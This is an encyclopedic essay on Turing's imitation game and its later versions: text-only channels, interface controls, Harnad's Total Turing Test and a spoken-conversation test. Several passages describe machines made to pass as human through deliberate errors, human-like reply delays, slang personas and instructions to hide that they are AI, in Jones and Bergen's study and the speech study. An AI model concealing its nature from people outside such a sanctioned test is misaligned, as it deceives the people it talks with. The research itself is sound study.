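# Text-only Turing tests and whether a test that all humans pass can be specified

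## Turing's imitation game and its rules

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a person exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to tell the human from the machine. Alan Turing (1912–1954), a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, described it in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950, calling it "the imitation game". The person asking the questions is called the interrogator, or judge, and the hidden players are called witnesses, a word Turing also used. Turing described the game in several forms and left some of its rules unstated, and many later disputes over whether a machine has passed arise because people have different forms and rules in mind.

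### The game of 1950

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with a party game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y, questions them, and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. Asked about the length of his hair, for example, he might reply that it is shingled (a short woman's cut) and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does little good, since the man can write the same thing. The answers are typed so that the players' voices don't reveal their sex.

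Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. Read literally, this leaves the machine playing against a woman. Eight pages later he restated the question with a digital computer as A and a man as B. He also described a game in which the interrogator questions two machines, one of them a digital computer imitating the other. He argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed could reproduce the behaviour of any machine that moves through a finite set of distinct states, so the interrogator could never tell the two apart. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) interprets these changes as Turing varying the conditions of a thought experiment, as physicists do, and never meaning any one version as the official protocol.

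Some commentators have concluded that the machine has to impersonate a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, disagreed, because the later passage gives the part of B to a man and because Turing said in 1952 that the machine must pretend to be a man. Copeland took the man–woman game to be a baseline, so that the machine does well if it fools interrogators at least as often as a man posing as a woman does. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, called the man–woman game a red herring. Copeland's reading is the stronger one, because the comparison with the man–woman game is part of Turing's question.

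The score a machine must match is high. For *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) ran 37 man–woman games at a New Zealand university, with no time limit. The interrogators named the players correctly in 16 games (43%), which is not statistically different from chance.

### The question that the game replaces

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the game. He argued that if "machine" and "think" were defined by ordinary usage, the answer would have to be sought in an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. Ordinary usage would also have ruled out thinking machines in advance. Gonçalves cites a dictionary definition current in 1950 that contrasts a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will, which makes a thinking machine a contradiction in terms. One of Turing's first critics quoted this definition against him.

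Turing called the old question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and offered one that people could in principle settle by playing a game and counting the results. This seems to conflict with the longest section of his paper, "Contrary Views on the Main Question", which answers nine objections to the idea of machine thought. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing used the game to answer the objections. For example, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of emotions that it felt. Turing answered with an imaginary oral examination in which the author of a sonnet defends its wording line by line, and asked what Jefferson would say if a machine could do that. This resolves most of the conflict but not all of it, because Turing admitted that he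 could not abandon the old question altogether, as people would disagree about whether the new one was a fair substitute.

Turing asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well in the game. The computers of 1950 would have done badly. He called doing well a criterion for thinking, but doing badly does not show that a player can't think. A man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, though he certainly thinks. Similarly, a machine might think too differently from a man to play the game well.

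### The forecast for the year 2000

Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. He measured storage in what are now called bits, so this capacity is about 125 megabytes, some six thousand times the figure he gave for the Manchester computer of his day.

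An interrogator with a 70% chance of being right has a 30% chance of taking the machine for the human. A witness's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks that witness as the human, so Turing was forecasting a win rate of at least 30% for the machine. If the interrogator guessed at random, the machine would win 50% of games. At 30%, the interrogator is still doing much better than guessing, and the human witness wins more than twice as many games as the machine.

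Turing's 70% figure is a forecast, not a pass mark (the score at which a witness counts as having passed). He introduced it as one of his own beliefs, along with the belief that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", and he went on to defend publishing conjectures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* accordingly separates the factual question of whether machines reach the 70% level from the question of whether a machine that reached it would thereby show thought or intelligence.

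A remark Turing made in 1952 also supports this reading. According to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. He may have grown more cautious since 1950, but the two predictions are compatible if he considered fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes well short of success.

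The organisers of a 2014 event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death made this mistake when they announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test. They based the announcement on the 70% figure, and Temtsin and colleagues object that this treats Turing's prediction as a scoring rule.

Gonçalves goes further and treats even the experiment as rhetoric. Turing wrote that the only satisfactory support for his beliefs would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves reads the 30% of wrong identifications as a way of expressing, in round numbers, what it would be like to live among people who talk of thinking machines as a matter of course. Turing's paper also gives some support to a more literal reading, since he remarked that it would be easy to satisfy the conditions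 of the game, use a number of interrogators and compile statistics. But he never wrote out all the conditions, so anyone who wants to run the game has to supply the missing ones.

### The radio version of 1952

*Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952) is a BBC radio discussion of the test between Turing, Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who chaired it. Turing changed the game for this audience by replacing the single interrogator with a jury, whose members question one hidden witness at a time. Each jury judges many times, and the witness is sometimes a real man. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury.

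Some of the witnesses are real men because jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled by a machine could otherwise answer "machine" every time. With people among the witnesses, that policy produces errors, so the jurors have to attend to what each witness writes. The one-witness form had a precedent in 1950, when Turing likened the game "with the player B omitted" to the viva voce, the oral examination by which a teacher finds out whether a pupil understands a subject or has learnt it by rote.

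Turing let the jurors type anything, whether or not it was a question. The machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. According to IEEE Spectrum, these might include posing as a foreigner with a poor grasp of local culture and vocabulary.

He also said that the jurors should not be experts about machines, which matches the "average" interrogator of 1950. Gonçalves explains this rule by pointing to a 1948 report in which Turing observed that people have little temptation to see intelligence in a thing once they can explain and predict its behaviour. Experts would therefore tend to explain the machine's success away. Gonçalves adds that a verdict from ordinary people would show that public opinion about machines had changed, which was the subject of Turing's second forecast. The drawback of the rule is that a machine may beat lay jurors and still fail against someone who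 knows what to ask.

### Three-party and two-party tests

Nearly all later experiments derive from two designs. In a three-party test, the interrogator questions one human and one machine and must say which is the human. In a two-party test, the interrogator questions a single witness and must say whether it is a human or a machine.

In a three-party test, the win rates of the machine and the human witnesses always add up to 100%, so if a machine wins 30% of its games, the human witnesses win 70%. An interrogator also can't default to calling every witness a machine. In a two-party test, verdicts are independent of one another, so a machine's score doesn't determine the human pass rate, which is the share of real human witnesses judged to be human. Interrogators who judge a machine to be human 30% of the time might accept 95% of real humans, or only 35%. A two-party score therefore means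 little without the human pass rate.

### What a full specification must fix

To run either version of Turing's test, an experimenter has to settle at least five things: the channel (the medium through which interrogator and witness communicate), the witnesses, the interrogator, the time limit and the pass mark. Turing specified these only in part.

| To be fixed | 1950 paper | 1952 broadcast |
|---|---|---|
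| Channel | Typed text | Typed text |
| Witnesses | A machine and a human, together | One at a time, sometimes a real man |
| Interrogator | One "average" person | A jury with no experts on machines |
| Time limit | None; five minutes occurs only in the forecast | None |
| Pass mark | Errors as frequent as in the man–woman game | A considerable proportion of the jury taken in |

The lack of an agreed time limit matters. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, used limits ranging from 5 to 25 minutes a game. When Temtsin and colleagues let interrogators stop whenever they liked, games between a computer and a human lasted about 14 minutes on average, and games between a man and a woman about 24. A short limit therefore cuts off many interrogators before they are ready to decide. Any fixed limit also favors a chatbot that writes long answers, because they leave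 the interrogator less time to ask questions.

The test must also specify the human witnesses, since an experimenter can make the machine's task harder or easier by changing their age or linguistic ability, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. How much coaching to permit the machine is also unsettled. Gonçalves holds that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, and quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing condemned arranging a machine's education to produce a predetermined result as a gross form of cheating. That condition would disqualify Eugene Goostman and probably most entrants in most contests. It is stricter than some of what Turing wrote. In his 1950 paper, he described a machine "programmed for playing the game" that deliberately makes arithmetic mistakes to mislead the interrogator.

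Turing did not specify the number of games either, and a pass mark is hard to apply without it. One experiment with ChatGPT-4 consisted of ten games. A machine with a true win rate of 30% will win five or more games out of ten about 15% of the time by luck, and so will sometimes wrongly appear to match the human witness.

These practical choices raise two larger questions. The first is which differences between people and machines a test should hide from the interrogator. Typed text hides the machine's voice but not its speed and accuracy at arithmetic, which Turing expected the machine to disguise. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to do an addition and gets it wrong by 100. The second question is whether people pass. Whenever a machine wins a three-party test, the interrogator has mistaken a human for a machine. Turing had the jury question real men as well,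 to keep the jurors careful, but he did not specify how many of those men they had to recognise.

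## What a text-only channel removes and what it leaves

Turing's imitation game began as a party game between a man and a woman, with typed answers to hide the players' voices. Ideally, he wrote, a teleprinter (a keyboard that works a printer at the other end of a wire) would connect the two rooms, but an intermediary could repeat the questions and answers instead. He kept this arrangement when he put a machine in the man's place, but by then he had a further reason for it.

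### Turing's case for typed answers

A further reason was that the game draws a "fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. In 1950 no engineer could make a material indistinguishable from human skin. Turing allowed that this might one day be possible, but he saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh. So the interrogator may not see, touch or hear the other players. They may brag as much as they like about their charms, strength or heroism, but the interrogator can't ask for a demonstration. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

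Turing returned to the point in a BBC talk in May 1951, explaining that with typewritten questions and answers one need not consider "such irrelevant matters" as how faithfully a machine can imitate the human voice. He hoped nobody would work hard at giving machines a human shape, because the results would have something of the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers. In the 1952 discussion he said he was not interested in the fact that the brain has the consistency of cold porridge. Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum, describes the test as filtering out differences that have no bearing on whether computers can think.

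A text-only test removes several hard engineering problems. The machine needs no robot body, artificial skin, face or speech synthesis, and it doesn't have to see or hear because the questions reach it as characters. It still has to do whatever a person can do in writing, and Turing thought that question and answer could cover almost any field of human endeavour. In his examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

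Turing also doubted that a machine needs a complete body to learn. It might have no eyes, and without legs it could not go out and fill the coal scuttle. But he cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood, as evidence that education is possible whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. The example is weaker than he suggested, since Keller learned language through touch, with a teacher spelling words into her hand. Critics who think bodily abilities belong in the test can cite the same case.

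### The channel as an experimental control

Typed text keeps appearance from influencing the interrogator in the imitation game, much as a placebo that looks like the real drug keeps appearance from influencing opinions in a drug trial. Danaher (2016), in *Reverse Turing Tests*, discusses an argument by the legal scholar Brett Frischmann, who stresses the importance of the "constructed environment" of rules and rooms in Turing's design. On Frischmann's account, Turing restricted what the interrogator could observe because he wanted evidence about one particular capability, thinking like a human.

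Turing wanted to keep out any signal that did not come through the teleprinter, including telepathy. He believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and imagined a telepathic man who names the suit of a card in the interrogator's hand 130 times out of 400, while a machine guessing at random gets perhaps 104 right. The interrogator would then be able to identify the man. Turing compared this to a player listening with his ear to the wall, and proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room".

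Probability theory gives an exact limit on what an interrogator can achieve through a given channel. Suppose that the interrogator questions a single witness in some fixed way, and that the witness is equally likely to be a human or a machine. Let x stand for everything the interrogator sees, including the timing and layout of the words as well as the words themselves. Call this the transcript. A human witness produces each possible transcript with some probability P(x), and a machine produces it with some probability Q(x). The total variation distance between the two distributions is

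TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible transcripts. It equals 0 if the human and the machine produce every transcript equally often, and 1 if no transcript could come from both. It also equals the largest gap between P(A) and Q(A), the human's and the machine's chances of producing a transcript that belongs to A, over all sets of transcripts A.

Any method of judging comes down to choosing a set A of transcripts to call human. An interrogator who does this is right about a human witness with probability P(A) and right about a machine with probability 1 − Q(A). At even odds, the overall accuracy is

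½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)).

Since P(A) − Q(A) can't exceed TV(P,Q), the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½TV(P,Q). An interrogator reaches this accuracy by answering "human" whenever P(x) exceeds Q(x). This takes perfect knowledge of both distributions, which no real interrogator has, so real accuracy will usually be lower.

Turing reasoned in a similar way about one special case. A differential analyser was a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities, and a digital computer can't predict its answers exactly. Turing proposed that the computer choose its answer at random. Asked for the value of π, it might answer 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 or 3.16 with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. If the analyser gives those answers with the same probabilities, the total variation distance for that question is zero, and asking it once doesn't help the interrogator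 tell the two machines apart.

Narrowing the channel cannot increase the total variation distance. Narrowing a channel means replacing the transcript with something computed from it, such as giving the interrogator the written words of a telephone call instead of the sound. Someone who heard the call could apply any rule that an interrogator applies to the written words, by ignoring everything except the words, so the best listener does at least as well as the best reader.

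If a voice sounds synthetic in 90% of calls with a machine and 10% of calls with a human, and nothing else distinguishes the callers, the total variation distance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the best interrogator is right 90% of the time. If a text-only channel removes the voice, and the best remaining cue, such as a stiff turn of phrase, appears in 55% of the machine's conversations and 45% of the human's, the distance falls to 0.1 and the best accuracy to 55%, although the machine is no better at conversation. These numbers are invented, but the sound of a voice can matter a great deal in practice. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test of spoken conversation in which judges took human speakers of English for human 86.7% of the time and the most convincing machine voice for human 37.8% of the time.

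The figures of 90% and 55% also hold in a three-party test with a single yes-or-no cue. In the voice example, the interrogator hears one synthetic-sounding voice and one natural voice in 82% of games, and choosing the natural voice is right in 81 of every 82 of these. In the other 18%, the voices sound alike, so the interrogator has to guess and is right half the time. The total accuracy is 81% + 9% = 90%. When a cue varies by degree, as message length does, comparing two witnesses can be more accurate than judging one.

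This limit applies to an ideal interrogator. In a real experiment, an interrogator may do better with less information, for instance if a warm synthetic voice would have won their trust.

Second, the theorem covers only the removal of information. Switching from a telephone call to a typed chat does more than remove sound, because people express themselves differently at a keyboard and make typing errors. Moving a test from speech to typing therefore usually makes the players harder to tell apart, but it is not guaranteed to.

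Third, weak cues accumulate. Turing's telepathic man names 32.5% of the cards correctly, against 25% for a guesser. The best interrogator could tell the two apart only 54% of the time after one card, but about 95% of the time after 400. A time limit shortens the transcript, so in this respect it works like a narrower channel.

The limit also helps in interpreting results. A machine that wins about half its games has not shown that the distance is zero, because the interrogators may have overlooked a usable difference. If it wins far more than half, a difference must exist. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when instructed to play a particular sort of person. Reversing the interrogators' verdicts would have identified the human 73% of the time, so the transcripts contained enough information to separate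 the players, but the interrogators misread it.

### The cues that survive in text

Turing's sample exchange contains several of these cues. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and a person could get 105621 by forgetting to carry a one from the tens column to the hundreds. Later the witness takes 15 seconds over a chess problem and gets it right. Turing does not reveal whether the witness is the man or the machine, and the answers would suit either. An instant, correct sum would give a computer away by what Turing called its "deadly accuracy", so he expected it to make deliberate mistakes. These would have to be believable, and Turing thought that a mechanical fault might show itself in a bad choice of mistake.

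**Reply time.** People need time to read, think and type, and longer replies take them longer. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) used this to look for participants in an online experiment who might have used AI to write their answers. Length and response time rose together (rank correlation 0.70), and the researchers inspected everyone who had produced more than about 4.3 characters a second. Some of the answers had clear marks of AI writing, such as oddly structured reasoning over several paragraphs, but many others came from people who had written something short and fast. Reply time is therefore a useful warning sign but a poor basis for deciding whether AI wrote a reply.

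**Typing errors.** In the 1952 broadcast Turing allowed the machine to make spelling mistakes and to wait a bit before answering. He added that it couldn't smudge the paper, "any more than one can send smudges by telegraph". The channel determines which errors can count as evidence. A hand-operated teleprinter prints each letter as the sender strikes the key, so it passes on hesitations and false starts, whereas a chat program that sends only finished messages hides them.

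Language models tend to write at length unless told not to, which can give them away, but length is only part of what judges notice. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and language models met in chat rooms of four, and the human judges reached an accuracy of 72%. Average message length differed a good deal between model families, but the judges' accuracy stayed fairly stable.

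**Style.** A transcript preserves style as well as subject matter. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) measured punctuation, contractions, references to emotion, readability and variety of vocabulary, and coded redundancy and factual errors by hand. It also measured detail separately from length by keeping only the distinct words in each answer, since a long answer may contain little detail. In Jones and Bergen's study, 27% of the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts concerned linguistic style, such as a typing error or a "humanly" turn of phrase, and 23% concerned the flow of the exchange, such as a witness dodging questions.

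A machine that can answer questions on tax law, Portuguese grammar and organic chemistry in one sitting knows too much to resemble an ordinary person. Verdicts based on a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate in Jones and Bergen's study. One interrogator chose a witness as the human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know".

A text-only channel hides a machine's physical shortcomings, but the machine must still conceal strengths such as fast arithmetic and broad knowledge, because these fall on the intellectual side of Turing's line between physical and intellectual capacities. Turing accepted this disadvantage because he thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well anyway.

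### The interface controls in Jones and Bergen's study

Jones and Bergen built their test to look like an ordinary messaging program, with the interrogator's two conversations side by side. The interrogator always wrote first, so that neither witness had to choose an opening line. Players could send only one message at a time, of at most 300 characters. The software briefly delayed the machines' replies in proportion to the lengths of the interrogator's message and the reply, to roughly imitate the time it takes to read one and type the other.

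| Cue | Control | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reply time | Delay proportional to message length | Time spent thinking |
| Message length | Limit of 300 characters | Typical length below the limit |
| Bursts of several short messages | One message at a time | Rhythm of the exchange |
| Style and typing errors | None in the interface; instructions to the model | Wording, tone, spelling |
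| Knowledge | None in the interface; recent news and local facts in the instructions | Knowing too much |

The 300-character limit on messages stops a model from using up the game with long answers, but it also reduces the evidence the interrogator gets. At an ordinary typing speed of 220 to 260 characters a minute, a person needs 70 to 80 seconds to fill a message and could fill only about four in five minutes. A typical five-minute game contained eight messages, about four of them from the witness, so the interrogator usually had at most 1,200 characters from each witness to go on.

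The delay is a cruder control because it accounts for reading and typing but not for thought. Turing's question "Add 34957 to 70764" has 18 characters and the answer has six, so at four characters a second, a delay based on length would be six seconds. Turing's witness took 30. An interrogator could ask both witnesses for a hard sum, then ask an easy question of the same length, and look for the witness whose timing didn't change. Few interrogators in the study would have noticed, since they mostly made small talk and asked about opinions and feelings.

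Other researchers have imitated human timing in more detail. In *Who are you?* (2026), a language model took on a personal identity, using a profile of the person's writing style and a store of past messages. The software waited ten seconds, or longer if the model was still composing, plus a small random interval. It then displayed the reply letter by letter at 40 words a minute. A reply took about 25 seconds in total. The waiting time still didn't depend on how hard a question would be for a person.

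Both studies disguise the machine's timing and leave the humans' unchanged. A stricter control would treat all witnesses alike, for example by holding every message until a fixed time had passed. If every witness answered within that time, reply times would be identical and would contribute nothing to the total variation distance. Conversation would be stilted, and the fixed time would have to be long enough for the slowest human. But the experimenter would no longer have to guess how long a person takes to reply, and nobody could object that the software was helping the machine imitate a human.

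No interface can do the same for style, because style is in the words. Jones and Bergen handled it through the instructions they gave the models. In the more successful version, they told the model to answer as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also supplied recent news and details that the human players would know, such as the pay for taking part or the courses offered by the psychology department. Without the personality instructions, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games, though the channel and delays were the same. Style evidently carries a great deal of information even when voice and face are hidden.

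### How clean the line is

Whether a cue is incidental depends on what the test is meant to detect. If the test is for thinking, one can ask what people would conclude about a human with the same trait. Typing fast, spelling perfectly or writing long messages wouldn't make anyone doubt that a person thinks, so these cues are incidental and an experimenter has good reason to hide them. A person who contradicted themselves in every second sentence, or couldn't connect a question with the one before it, would raise real doubts about their understanding, and a test of thinking should let those signs through.

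Timing and evasion are harder to classify. A witness who hesitates before answering a question about a dead parent, or who answers a difficult question far too quickly, reveals something about how they understood it. If the delay before each reply is computed from its number of characters, the hesitation disappears, and an answer to a difficult question may appear too quickly. Hiding timing removes some of the evidence that people use to judge each other in conversation. Evasion is ambiguous because a person may dodge a question out of shyness and a machine because it has no answer.

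Style is a mixed case for a similar reason. Slang and missing capital letters show nothing about thought, but choosing a tone that suits the listener requires some grasp of who the listener is. Instructions to use slang give a model the surface of this skill. How far that undermines the result depends on whether the skill counts as part of the ability being tested. If the test is meant to measure resemblance to people, every cue in the text is relevant, and the experimenter should not hide any of them.

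A text-only channel also lets through some evidence of the body, because physical experience affects what people write. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) argued that a computer could pass a rigorous typed test only if it had experienced the world as humans do. He used what he called subcognitive questions, which probe the associations a person forms unconsciously over a lifetime. According to French, such questions can reveal even physical differences between the players. For instance, an interrogator might ask a witness to bend the ring finger into the palm while keeping the others straight, and report what happens to the little finger. A person can try it, but a machine has to get the answer some other way.

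Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer with no body can give suitable answers by using statistics about people's words, because people write a great deal about what they see, feel and associate. Later evidence favours Turney, at least for ordinary interrogators. In Jones and Bergen's study, asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, and they suggest this is because the models' training data contain a great deal of writing about such experiences. This doesn't refute French, who had in mind a rigorous test by someone who prepares the questions carefully, but it shows that a lack of bodily experience need not be visible in a few minutes of typed conversation.

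Turing seems to have noticed that the typed game doesn't completely separate physical from intellectual capacities. When he returned to his estimate of 10⁹ bits of storage, he added that it would do "at any rate against a blind man". He believed that the brain probably uses most of its storage to retain visual impressions, so a sighted opponent would have more to draw on, even in typing. The typed game removes any direct demonstration of physical capacities, so the machine only has to write as if it had them.

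### People whom typing helps or hinders

A text-only channel removes irrelevant differences between people and machines, but it may also introduce differences among people. Some people find typing easier than speaking. After meeting Turing in 1950, a BBC producer reported "a definite hesitation in his speech" and doubted that he would make a good broadcaster. Nobody would have noticed the hesitation on a teleprinter. Deaf people, people who stammer and people with strong accents may also find it easier to show what they think in writing.

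A text-only channel puts some people at a disadvantage. A person who types 15 words a minute needs about four minutes to fill a 300-character message, which is most of a five-minute game. Dyslexia, poor eyesight, an injured hand or an unfamiliar language can each make written replies short and late. Young children and the hundreds of millions of adults who can't read can't take part at all. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, and by the same standard the test should not penalise these people, who can all think, for difficulty with reading or typing.

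How a person's typing affects the verdict is hard to predict. An interrogator may take a slow reply full of mistakes as a sign of a human, which would favour struggling typists over fluent ones. Careful writers would then be more likely to be judged machines, because they make few errors, use no slang and may sound like a language model. Danaher points out that the constructed environment can make people seem like machines as well as machines seem like people, and that judges have mistaken humans for machines because of how the humans conversed.

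P, as defined above, is the distribution of transcripts from the people the experimenter recruits. Undergraduates who chat on their phones all day and retired farmers produce different distributions, and a machine's transcripts may be close to the undergraduates' but far from the farmers'. An experimenter can make timing and spelling less revealing by recruiting only quick, practised typists, but then the result applies only to people like them.

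## Putting voice, face and body back into the test

Turing hid the players' bodies because he thought looks and strength had nothing to do with thinking. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agreed about looks, but argued that Turing was wrong to also exclude how people use their bodies to recognise things, handle them and find their way around. Harnad thought words get their meaning from these activities. If he is right, a typed test leaves out the abilities that the typed answers depend on.

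### Harnad's Total Turing Test

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), Harnad proposed a Total Turing Test, in which the candidate is a robot. It must do everything that ordinary people can do among real objects and people, including hold a conversation, and nobody should be able to tell its behavior from a person's. An interrogator could hand it a parcel, ask it to find the sharpest knife in a drawer or take it for a walk. Its abilities must match a person's for as long as anyone cares to check, not just for five minutes.

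One of his reasons comes from the problem of other minds. Nobody can observe anyone else's thoughts, so people infer that others have minds from their behaviour, without examining their brains. A robot that passed the total test would meet the standard people apply to one another. Anyone who denied it a mind would need a reason that didn't apply equally to other people. A machine that only exchanges messages meets a small part of this standard.

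His other reason is the symbol grounding problem, which he described in a 1990 paper of that name. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese could go from definition to definition forever without finding out what any of the words refers to. Harnad thought that a program that handles only symbols is in the same position, and that its words have meaning only for the people who read them.

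His solution was to connect some words directly to things through the senses. A child learns to pick out horses and stripes by seeing many examples and having adults correct the mistakes. Someone can then tell the child that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and the child will recognise the first zebra it meets. "Zebra" gets its meaning from two words that the child has already grounded by looking. Most of a person's vocabulary can come from descriptions like this, provided that enough basic words are connected to things.

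Harnad also used the senses to limit an argument by the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 Searle imagined himself in a room, answering messages in Chinese by following written rules. His answers passed for a native speaker's, although he understood no Chinese. Harnad accepted this as an argument against understanding in a machine that only manipulates symbols, since Searle does everything that such a machine does. But a robot with a camera also turns light into signals, and Searle can't do that by following rules about symbols. He must either look at the scene himself, and so see it, or have a device do it for him, and so no longer do everything the robot does. Searle's argument therefore doesn't apply to the robot, though this doesn't prove that the robot understands anything.

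Harnad predicts that a machine will need a robot's abilities to pass even the typed test, because the interrogator will eventually ask something that only experience of the world can answer. Language models have made this prediction less likely to be right. GPT-4.5, which learned mostly from written material, won 73% of its games in Jones and Bergen's test. Harnad can reply that five minutes is far short of a lifetime of letters, but he was surprised too, and *Language Writ Large* (2024) asks how ChatGPT could do so much without grounding. He also makes the philosophical claim that words would mean nothing to a machine without a robot's abilities even if it passed, which no score in a typed test can confirm or refute.

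### The ladder from words to brains

Harnad later arranged these tests into a hierarchy, in *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2000). The levels in the middle matter most here.

| Level | What the machine must match | How someone could catch it out |
|---|---|---|
| T2 | Everything people can do in words alone | By writing to it |
| T3 | T2, plus everything people can do with their senses and bodies | By living alongside it |
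| T4 | T3, plus the internal workings of the body and brain | By examining its insides |

Below T2 he placed "toy" models that reproduce a fragment of human ability, such as playing chess, and above T4 a machine that no physical measurement could distinguish from a person. Each step up rules out more possible designs. Many designs might produce good letters, fewer could also cook dinner, and fewer still would show the right activity in a brain scanner.

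Harnad settled on T3 because T2 leaves words ungrounded and T4 is too strict, since nobody knows which features of the brain a mind needs and which are accidents of evolution. He saw brain research as a possible source of hints for building a T3 robot, but not as part of the test. On his view, a silicon T3 robot would pass, and opening its head afterwards would not change the result. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that biology itself matters.

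### Paralysed and blind people

An obvious objection to T3 is that many people couldn't pass it. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, can't fetch a knife from a drawer, and a blind person can't describe a photograph, but both can think. They are counterexamples to the claim that thought requires a working body, and without that claim it is unclear why a machine should need one.

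The objection succeeds against T3 as a requirement for having a mind, but it is much weaker against T3 as evidence of one. Like Turing's game, the total test can be one that only thinkers would pass, even if some thinkers fail it. The objection also doesn't refute the argument about grounding. A person with locked-in syndrome usually had years of ordinary experience before the illness or injury, and still sees and hears. People blind from birth can touch, hear and move through the world. Helen Keller, Turing's own example, learned her words by touch. Someone who learned a language with no senses at all would count against Harnad, but there is no known case of this.

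But if, as this reply holds, what matters is that the thinker has at some time been in contact with things, an interrogator can't establish that from its present performance. A test that demands full bodily performance also excludes far more people than a typed one. The typed test already fails people who can't read, and T3 would also fail infants, the very frail and most people with serious physical disabilities.

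### A species test and an animal test

The philosopher Paul Schweizer thought even T3 was too easy. In *The Truly Total Turing Test* (1998), he pointed out that a robot could pass by using a language, games and skills that people had invented and its designers had copied into it. He therefore wanted to test robots as a kind, by asking whether a community of them, left to itself, would develop something comparable to human language and culture.

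This would be strong evidence, but it would take too many generations to run on a product. It also changes what passing means for people, because no individual human invented language and each person would pass only by belonging to a species that did. One could object that a clever robot built after language existed is in much the same position as a clever child.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test" of abilities that people share with other animals. The test, described in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Through NeuroAI* (2023), compares an artificial animal with a living one in the same surroundings. They suggested testing an artificial beaver on building a dam and an artificial squirrel on jumping through trees. They thought moving and perceiving might be harder to engineer than language, because those skills evolved over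 hundreds of millions of years and language evolved in far less time. The test involves no speech, so a machine can't pass by imitating what people write. But an artificial squirrel that passed would provide no evidence about the kind of thinking that Turing asked about.

### A test of spoken conversation

No existing robot could seriously attempt T3, but experimenters can already give the machine a voice. For *Human or Machine?*, Xiang Li, Jiabao Gao and colleagues ran a two-party test of nine speech-to-speech systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3. In a recording studio, 28 volunteers from ten countries and regions chatted with the systems about everyday topics, typically for 20 to 60 seconds. Everyone used the same opening line with each system.

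In pilot runs, the systems kept saying they were assistants, or behaved like assistants without saying so. The researchers tried three remedies. A volunteer could open with an opinion, such as a remark about people who shower in the morning, to start a chat rather than ask for help. The system could also be given a role, such as the volunteer's mother discussing an exam result, or be asked directly to sound more human and not reveal what it was. The researchers later excluded conversations in which a system revealed what it was, switched to the wrong language or became aggressive.

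For comparison, they assembled 673 dialogues between people. Volunteers recorded some of these with the same opening lines, and the rest came from three published collections. Real people often talk over each other, which many of the systems could not do, so the researchers dropped many of the dialogues with interruptions. In all the recordings, they evened out the pauses between speakers and the volume of the two voices. They also made 144 "pseudo-human" dialogues, in which text-to-speech programs read a script, with background noise added.

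The judges were 397 people playing an online game with points and a leaderboard. They heard five recordings a round and decided after each one whether the second speaker was a human or a machine, but they could not ask questions. The game collected 2,968 judgments, an average of about 7.5 per player.

Judges correctly identified the real people as human in 87% of cases in English and 70% in Chinese. They mistook the nine systems for human in 7% to 31% of cases. Judges who were very familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those least familiar with it. Gender and education made little difference.

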